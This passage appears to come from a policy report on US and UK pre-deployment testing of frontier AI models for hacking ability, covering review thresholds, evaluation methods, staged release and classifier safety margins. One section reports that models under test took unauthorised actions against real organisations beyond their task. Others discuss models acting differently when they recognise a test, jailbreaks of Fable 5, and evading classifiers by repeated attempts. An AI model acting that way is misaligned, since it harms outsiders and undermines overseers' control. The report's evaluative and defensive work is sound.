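- Officials asked for models as close to public release as possible. A test of the near-final version is more likely to hold once people are using the model, but the review then overlaps less with the developer's own work and so adds more delay.
- During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have only limited access to it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to include the developer's own staff. If so, a review could slow research on the next model as well as the release of this one.
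- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Open-weight models are outside the framework, which also disclaims any restriction on them once they are released.

The last of these leaves the largest gap. A closed model that can break into company networks may go through a month of testing, while an open-weight model with the same ability goes through none, even though its developer can't withdraw it after release. As Nolan points out, the gap includes the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. American developers of open-weight models might have volunteered for an American review, even if Chinese developers might not have.

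The list of trusted partners is still secret, and so is whether any foreign government can be on it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

It is also unclear whether the reviews have begun. In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He did not name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or using it to test the security of classified networks. The NSA also wants these models for its own work, and it was already trying out Anthropic's Mythos to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese and Russian ones. So his remark is weak evidence that the agency intends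 to test every model before release.

Pressure to publish the framework grew in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led 28 organisations in asking the President to release it. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that parts might have to stay secret but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued to enforce a freedom of information request for the framework and its legal basis. The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, and no official text appears to have come out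 since.

### Four ways to draw the line

**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union uses 10²⁵. A developer can work out a model's training compute before training begins by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, times six. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

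That model is above the European threshold but below the American one. Suppose the developer then uses another 10²⁴ operations to reward the model for breaking into practice networks. It may become very good at hacking, but its total rises only to 2.5 × 10²⁵. A video generator that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations is above both thresholds even if it cannot write a working program. Compute thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take a quarter of that in two years.

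Executive Order 14409 selects models by measured capability, which is closer to what officials care about. The drawback is that someone has to run tests on a model before knowing whether the government needs to test it, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose the threshold is solving half the tasks in a benchmark, and a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, it scores about 10%, far below the threshold. With 20 independent attempts, its chance of solving each task rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, which puts it far above the threshold. A quick test would miss this model, but a patient attacker could easily make 20 attempts.

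A capability threshold can also cover models needlessly. Holding back a closed model for 30 days protects almost nobody if anyone can already download an open-weight model that is just as good at hacking.

**Hazard levels.** The government could use several hazard levels instead of a single threshold. Laboratories handle microbes at one of four biosafety levels, with the strictest for viruses such as Ebola, and nuclear regulators demand more of a power station than of a small research reactor. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a paper from November 2026, is based on such systems. A model that can find only well-known flaws might need a two-day check, while one that can break into a well-defended network unaided might need a month of testing and closely guarded servers.

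One weakness of the comparison with microbes is that a model can become more dangerous after officials classify it, whereas Ebola is equally dangerous whichever laboratory holds it. Officials might put a chatbot on the lowest level because it cannot run programs, and miss the danger when a customer connects it to hacking tools. They might also put a drug-discovery model on a high level because it contains a lot of information about toxins, and impose needless precautions on a copy that never leaves one secure laboratory.

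In a May 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended choosing companies instead of models. It argued that a system's abilities now come partly from the computing power and software around the model, so any threshold based on the model alone may soon be out of date. The group suggested covering developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the past year, or frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. It would count affiliated companies together so that developers could not avoid coverage by splitting up.

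A company can easily tell whether it is covered, and small firms avoid the paperwork. But a start-up that spends $60 million training a specialised hacking model and has few customers falls below both thresholds. And if the government tested every release by a large developer, it would spend time on products such as a small speech-transcription program.

All four methods can miss a model that its developer never releases. The order's 30 days count back from a planned release, so a company that uses a powerful model only internally has no date to count from. Nolan notes that an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in a hacking incident in the summer. The America First Policy Institute proposes covering any system above the order's capability threshold, whatever its stage of development. De Mooy identifies another gap, because several models working together, with shared memory and tools, may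 be able to do things none of them can do alone.

Since each method fails on different models, it makes sense to combine them. De Mooy suggests using compute or a similar measure only as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous abilities and another review when later training changes the model. The first screen can be wide if the check that follows is short. A needless two-day check burdens a developer very little, whereas a model the screen misses may do serious harm before anyone notices. A wide screen would be much harder to justify if it led to a fixed 30-day review.

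### Does secrecy favour the largest companies?

A developer that knows the threshold can plan for a review, assign staff to it and tell customers when to expect the model. Because the criteria are classified, a developer may learn only at the last minute that officials want a month with its product. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray made this point soon after the order appeared, and added that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry that firms left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining.

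The largest companies have an advantage in information, because three of them commented on the draft while many smaller ones have never seen the result. It is less certain that they have an advantage in the market. They also bear most of the burden, since less advanced developers will probably be outside the framework and can release models without waiting. Smaller and open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models, but nobody has yet given an example of a customer who switched for that reason.

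The government has good security reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. If the NSA builds tasks from undisclosed attack techniques, publishing the tasks would teach those techniques to criminals and foreign governments. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then be a poor measure of real ability. If the exact threshold were public, a company might even submit a version that scores just below it.

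These reasons apply much less to the framework, which the order does not classify. A White House official acknowledged to Axios that it is unclassified but said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That remark expresses a preference without identifying any harm from publication. The government could publish the steps of the review, its time limits and developers' rights without revealing any test questions.

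Export controls offer a precedent for a middle course. De Mooy notes that officials have for decades published thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption keys, while keeping their methods of assessment classified. The comparison is imperfect, because anyone can count the bits in a key, while two competent teams may disagree about whether a model can break into a hardened network. Still, even a rough public description of the abilities that lead to a review would help a small developer more than the current lack of one.

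### The NSA as author and judge of the standard

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October, objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) had pointed out in June that the director can also decide when to share the assessments with developers.

The order contains some checks. The Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark, and the director must consult other officials before deciding, but can ignore their advice. If the NSA wrongly designates a model, its developer may lose up to a month, and if it wrongly clears one, the public may face a danger the government hasn't tested for. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders would have trouble detecting either error.

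The NSA also has a reason to designate models generously, because designation may give it early access to tools it wants for its own operations. It is also part of the Defense Department, which has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. In its May letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed that reviewers step aside when their part of the government is in litigation with the company under review. Such a rule might have kept the NSA's director from deciding on Anthropic's models. Foreign developers have a different reason to be cautious, because their own governments may object to their giving models to an American spy agency.

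Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. They already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and experience in cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from AI companies. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would take some time, which matters when the whole review lasts at most 30 days, but it could work at the same time as the NSA.

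These centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the NSA, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department. They could find an error in a benchmark, but if the department wanted a model for itself, they might be slower to say so. An assessor that also reported to Congress or a civilian agency would be in a better position to disclose the department's interest.

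## Running tests that are both fast and sound

Once officials choose a model, the order gives them at most 30 days with it. Building a good test can take months, so the speed of an evaluation depends mostly on how much testers prepared before the model arrived.

### The steps of an evaluation

Pre-deployment evaluations differ in detail, but most of them go through eight steps.

1. The developer and the government sign an agreement on who may use the model, where it will run and who will see the findings. Lawyers can do this once for all of a company's future models.
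2. The developer gives the testers access, ideally to two versions. On a version without safeguards, testers measure what the model itself can do. On the version meant for release, they measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Engineers can prepare the accounts and secure servers in advance.
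3. Testers choose the tasks. This is the slowest step if they start from nothing, and the one that gains most from preparation. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the British institute stopped relying on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player hunts for a hidden piece of data. They were too simple and unrealistic, and seldom included the monitoring that a real attacker has to evade. The institute began building whole simulated networks instead.
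4. Testers try to get the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. They rewrite the instructions, add tools, allow more computing and study failed attempts to see whether the model lacked the ability or only misunderstood the task. Software can try many variations at once, but each new model fails in its own way, and somebody has to read the failures.
5. Testers score the attempts. A program can check at once whether a model retrieved a protected file, while a chemist may need an hour to judge a long answer about a synthesis.
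6. They compare the scores with those of older models and human experts. A score of 60% is alarming if experts manage 20% and last year's model managed none, and unremarkable if last year's model also got 60%. Testers can collect all of these comparison scores beforehand.
7. They report to whoever decides on the release. A standard format saves a little time, but the testers still have to work out what the results mean.
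8. After the developer has fixed any problems, they test again. They need to repeat some tasks that went well the first time, because a change that blocks one jailbreak may open another or make the model refuse harmless requests. If an attack fails 100 times out of 100 after a fix, it could still succeed up to about 3% of the time.

Elicitation and retesting are the hardest steps to shorten because neither can begin until there is a model or a fix to work on, and both need skilled people.

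Testers can also save time by varying the number of runs. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop, which keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough. Suppose officials want to know whether a model succeeds at a task more than half the time. Five successes in five planned runs are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it does. But if the model's true success rate is 55%, testers need about 600 runs to distinguish it reliably from 50%.

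### CAISI's agreements and resources

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements allow evaluators to work in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. By May, NIST said, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

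UK AISI has reported research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years. That total is similar to CAISI's, but the two are hard to compare because CAISI may have evaluated the same model more than once, and a brief check of one skill counts as much as a month's work.

The difference in resources is clearer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer found that UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press, in the November report carried by ABC News, counted only the $10 million from Congress and put it at about an eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI has $80 million to $90 million a year.

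UK AISI also has somewhat less than twice as much money per staff member as CAISI, and it can spend the difference on computing and on outside firms that build tests. A bill that a House committee considered in June would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, about a quarter of UK AISI's.

CAISI has some of the most respected technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, but it has struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Transformer reported. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

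The centre has also become harder to observe. Later in May, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

Developers' published documents about their own models offer a partial substitute. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is suggestive, but developers decide what goes into these documents, and CAISI may have given them its findings in confidence. Its testing may also have had little influence. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, with little effect on the decision.

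### UK AISI's hardest network test

The best public example of a recent government test comes from Britain's AISI. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, covers two OpenAI models. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model must plan and carry out an entire attack by itself.

The network belongs to an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, followed many standard defensive practices and had experts review the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers did not deliberately leave a weak route for the model to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the accompanying technical paper, examines whether a model could discover and exploit a route by itself.

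The testers turned off the models' cyber safeguards and gave the models no internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the median computing cost of a success at about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

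UK AISI described both Astra models as doing "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

Results from the earlier ranges show how fast this ability has grown. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company in 32 steps. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* covers a later version of Mythos, which was also the first model to break into Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control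 system.

| Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

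Zero Energy had automated security controls but no defenders watching the network and responding, so the test provides no evidence about whether the models could have avoided detection. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but fewer ways in.

A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. All three presumably had the same advantage, so the error does not explain why two succeeded and one failed. However, it is unclear how well they would have done starting from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

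This affects how to read OpenAI's own rating of these models. OpenAI defines a "Critical" cyber capability, its highest level, in two ways. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. UK AISI said its results supported the rating, particularly on the second definition. There is strong evidence that the attacks were new, but weaker evidence that the models can manage one "from start to finish", because the setup error did part of the first stage for them. However, UK AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because further effort might draw out more ability.

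Because the safeguards were off, the test measured what someone who had stolen the model's weights, or who had a very good jailbreak, might achieve. OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had tighter safeguards. OpenAI published its account of the model's risks on 17 November, two weeks before the institute described the test publicly. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

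Most of the evaluator's time went into preparing the test. Designing, building and securing the range took five months, while all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra used about $2,000 of computing, if the median cost per run is close to the average. Some news coverage contrasted those five months with the model's five hours, but as Thesis9 noted, this compares making a test with passing it. It would be more useful to compare the model's time with that of skilled human attackers on the same network.

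UK AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but models succeeded the first time it was used. On METR's trend, the tasks that models can manage become about 2.6 times as long in five months. A range that is hard when its designers start work may therefore be easy by the time they finish, unless they aim well beyond what the best model can do when they start.

### How hurried tests go wrong

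Testers in a hurry may give a model poor instructions, few tools or too little computing, and conclude that it lacks an ability it has. One sign of this is a score that is still rising when the computing budget runs out. On The Last Ones, UK AISI plotted the number of steps each model completed against the number of tokens it used, up to 100 million, so that readers could see whether more tokens still helped. For some older models, it had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 that went on to 100 million. It also warned that GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken into Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Reports of failed tests should therefore state the budget, because a model that fails with $500 of computing might succeed with more.

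Leaked questions cause the opposite error, which testers can detect by writing new questions of the same difficulty. If a model gets 85% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones, the lower score is the better guide. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which is why Scale withheld the questions of its new chemistry test. Testers who run secret questions on a developer's servers still reveal them to the developer, so the agreement needs to forbid the company from keeping them.

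A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. It might be more careful than usual and so seem safer than it is, or it might treat the exercise as a game and do things it would avoid in real life. Testers can check for this by removing hints, such as artificial company names, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In the cyber tests that went wrong in July 2026, the instructions described the exercise as a capture-the-flag contest, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI could not establish how far the models believed they were in a fictional scenario.

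A test that every strong model passes can no longer rank them. Zero Energy could separate the two Astra models only by cost and speed, not by success rate. Tests with a wide range of difficulty stay useful longer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, includes an example of each kind. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short, well-defined challenges at least once, which leaves little room to measure improvement in its successors. FrontierCyber, in which models look for flaws in real software and hardware, still has plenty of room to measure improvement.

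| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra broke into one simulated network every time in the British test, but here it solved fewer than half of the hard challenges on real systems and none of the elite ones. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for AI.

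Too few runs can hide an ability or make luck look like progress. The later version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for the earlier one. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the newer version's favour nearly one time in five. The Zero Energy result is much firmer, because 12 successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under those conditions.

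### When models under test reached outside systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had breached real organisations during cyber evaluations, and the British institute, AISI, had a similar incident, which its *Incident Report* describes in detail.

On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. The institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, partly because an alert person outside the institute refused to cooperate, and the investigators found no evidence of real harm. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

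Judging by the figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This is not a general rate of misbehaviour, because most of the out-of-bounds actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind.

UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had not escaped. The access let them download tools and work as a human attacker would, and UK AISI had also turned off the developers' filters. Some copies of the exercise were misconfigured, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could succeed only by going beyond its task. But some agents went beyond their task even when they had everything they needed to finish it properly. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because testers had assumed that well-trained models would not need the instruction.

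UK AISI published some of its instructions to the models, so outsiders could judge the models' behaviour. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, concluded that the behaviour was "definitely beyond the scope of the assignment" but had not broken any explicit prohibition. An evaluator could therefore have reduced the risk with little effort by writing clearer instructions, although a model that ignores its intended scope might ignore those too.

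Testers now spend time on containment that they used to spend on other things. AISI has to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is building finer controls on what its ranges can connect to, and monitoring that can block a forbidden action during a test. It has also added checks that every task can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October, two months after the incident, AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

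Much of this work is done only once, because engineers can reuse the controls and monitoring for the next model. Checking the tasks and reviewing records of what the agents did are part of every evaluation, and both take more work as the number of runs grows. It makes sense for a small office with 30 days to build the containment before a model arrives and to have software do the first review of the records.

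Cutting off the internet may also make a test less realistic, since a real attacker can look things up and download tools. Zero Energy ran offline and the Astra models still succeeded, but a weaker model might fail offline and succeed with a connection. Testers can restore some realism by simulating the outside world. In September, AISI found in such simulations that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulations exposed no real person or company.

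### How to check a test's quality

An official who receives a report after three weeks needs a way to tell a good test from a hurried one. An outsider with enough access can check each of the four qualities that matter.

| Quality | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The score reflects the danger that officials care about | Compare the results with what people later manage to do with the model |
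| Coverage | The tasks include all the serious dangers | Ask for a list of the dangers tested and those left out |
| Independence | Nobody with an interest in the result controls the tasks or the report | Find out who paid, who chose the tasks and who can stop publication |
| Repeatability | A second competent team would get the same result | Have another team rerun some tasks with the same instructions and budget |

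Zero Energy does well on independence, since a government institute designed it, ran it and published its limitations along with the result. Its validity is mixed because it is closer to a real company than the institute's earlier ranges, which had almost no AISI-built defences and no penalty for setting off alarms, but it still lacked defenders. It also covers only one kind of danger, so a model that failed it might still be dangerous in biology.

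Gaps in coverage are the hardest flaw to notice in rushed testing, because a report can be accurate about everything it mentions and still omit the greatest danger. The secret threshold for choosing models concerns only hacking, which may lead agencies to neglect other dangers. Testers also can't rely on developers' intentions to decide what to test for. The Decoder reported that UK AISI has observed hacking ability increasingly appearing as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

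Validity takes the longest to check because the evidence comes after release. Before each release, an agency could write down what it expects users and attackers to be able to do with the model, then check those predictions six months later against what has happened. If the predictions are often wrong, the agency needs better tests.

Since June, outsiders have had little information to judge CAISI on any of these points. The Federation of American Scientists argued in October that people should accept AI's high-stakes outputs based on verifiable evidence, not merely on faith in institutions. The same standard can reasonably apply to the government's tests, and CAISI could start by publishing the number of runs, the computing budget and the dangers it tested for.

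### Shared platforms and outside testers

NIST took a step towards faster testing on 27 July by announcing a platform called AI Technology Evaluation. It will provide exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). As long as developers never see the data, testers can reuse it for one model after another. But outsiders can't repeat a test without the data. Giving a second team access to it would largely solve this problem.

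Outside testers are another way to save time. CAISI has too few people to build a difficult network, a chemistry test and a biology test at once, but three specialised companies could build them in parallel. They could also check each other's work and the government's. UK AISI, for instance, plans to have METR independently review its July incident.

Scale's chemistry test, DualChem, is an early result of this approach in the United States. Scale and CAISI developed it under a research agreement announced in February 2025, and Scale published it in October 2026. Experts assembled 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate. The best reached about 67%.

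The more useful finding was that models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous, and were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. A developer can work directly on this weakness in the safeguards. The test is less informative about "uplift", the extra help a model gives a beginner, which Scale also wanted to study. Accurate answers are useful only if a beginner can act on them, and to measure that, researchers would have to compare people with and without the model.

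The partnership also took about 20 months to publish its first test. Outside testers will not help much within a 30-day review unless the government hires them long before the review begins.

The companies that would do this work have an interest in more of it. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale "could easily go build this over and over again" for any subject the government cared about. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises the security company's simulated networks with a testimonial from UK AISI, whose earlier ranges the company helped design and build. Testing companies benefit when government customers are worried and when developers who buy tests are pleased with the results. Scale serves both the public and private sectors, so it could be evaluating its own customers' models.

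The government should still use outside testers despite these interests, because it has few other ways to expand its capacity quickly. Officials can limit the problem by choosing the subjects themselves, as Fenkell says they did for DualChem, and by paying the same fee whatever the result. They could also make testers disclose their income from AI developers, and have a second company repeat a sample of the work.

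## Deciding who gets a new model first

When a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer can still give the model to some people and keep it from others. American companies tried several ways of doing this in 2026, sometimes by choice and sometimes because officials asked them to.

### The options between full release and none

| Who gets the model | Who benefits | Who waits | What can leak |
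|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer, whose researchers work faster | Everyone else | The weights, if a thief or an insider copies them |
| The government | Agencies that defend their own networks or spy on foreign ones | Companies, hospitals and allies | Logins, or the weights if agencies hold a copy |
| Trusted partners | Large software makers and infrastructure operators, and indirectly their customers | Small firms, independent researchers and most foreign organisations | Logins, through any of the partners' employees and contractors |
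| Verified professionals | Security workers who can prove who they are | People who lack the paperwork | Logins, and dangerous output that an approved user passes on |
| The public, with safeguards | Nearly everyone, for most tasks | People whose legitimate work looks dangerous | Dangerous answers, through jailbreaks |
| Anyone, as downloadable weights | Everyone, including people who cannot send their data to a developer | Nobody | The whole model, permanently |

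A developer can combine these options or move from one to another. Copied weights are a more serious leak than a stolen account, because the developer can close the account but cannot recall the weights.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Both sell closed models and stand to gain if officials scrutinise open ones more closely. The warning may still be right, but their interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it.

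### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in credits to scan their own software and open-source programs.

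Anthropic looked for organisations whose software would cause the most damage if attackers broke into it. On 2 June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in fields such as power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements before getting access. Choosing this way favours software vendors, whose fixes reach all their customers. A short list can therefore protect many people, but it excludes organisations as small as a single rural hospital.

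The White House had opposed an earlier, smaller expansion to about 70 more organisations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials had security concerns and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them all without hindering the government's use. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint".

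*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a few members of a private online chat gained access to the model on the day it was announced by guessing where it was located. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used leaked information about the company's past practices. They reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

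David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 5,000 people had access and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be about 39%.

The partners' head start may also have been short. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, and in British tests it completed a simulated network attack as often as the April version of Mythos did. The public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards that made it harder for an attacker to use all of that ability. Even so, a plan that relies on a long head start needs a fallback in case a rival catches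 up within weeks.

### One model, two releases

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both. Mythos Preview had cost two and a half times as much.

Classifiers check what people ask Fable 5. Requests flagged as being about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry go to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic said at the launch that requests were rerouted in less than 5% of sessions on average. Because of this rerouting, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, according to Anthropic's technical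 document for the two models.

The 5% average includes users whom the classifiers affect very differently. A novelist might never notice them, while a biologist would have been unable to use the new model for most work questions. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. A developer can therefore lift restrictions by subject for the people who need it.

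The arrangement depends on how well the safeguards hold. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours trying to break them for rewards without finding a universal jailbreak. But researchers at UK AISI jailbroke Fable 5 within hours and came close to a universal jailbreak within days, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Few attackers are as skilled as that institute, but some foreign intelligence services are, and they could spend months on it.

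Export controls took both models offline on 12 June. Mythos 5 returned for some American organisations on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### What a wider safety margin costs

No classifier separates dangerous requests from harmless ones perfectly, so a developer has to choose which mistakes it prefers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin also makes small jailbreaks less serious, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless material blocked as a precaution.

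To illustrate the drawback with invented numbers, suppose users send 10,000 requests about software in a day, of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 are harmless.

| Margin | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Extra harmless blocks per extra harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90 | 99 | |
| Wide | 97 | 396 | 42 |
| Very wide | 99 | 990 | 297 |

Each widening of the margin catches fewer additional harmful requests than the last and blocks more people making honest requests. At the widest setting, ten out of every eleven blocked requests are harmless.

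Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the harmful requests would do. If each mistaken block wastes $15 of an engineer's time, moving from the wide margin to the very wide one costs about $4,500 for each extra harmful request it stops. That is a low price for stopping a request that would have helped someone shut down a hospital, but a high one if the request would have helped a teenager deface a friend's website.

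Sending blocked requests to a weaker model reduces the cost. If the weaker model's answers are good enough to reduce the average loss to $3, the $4,500 figure falls to about $900. It halves to about $450 if half of the mistaken blocks would have affected security professionals and those people can use a separate version. Anthropic could set a wider margin for the public because it had both a fallback model and a partners' version.

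The safeguards may be weaker against a persistent attacker than the table suggests. If a classifier misses 1% of harmful attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Developers therefore monitor accounts as well as single requests. Anthropic keeps traffic from its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, which some business customers may dislike because of confidentiality concerns.

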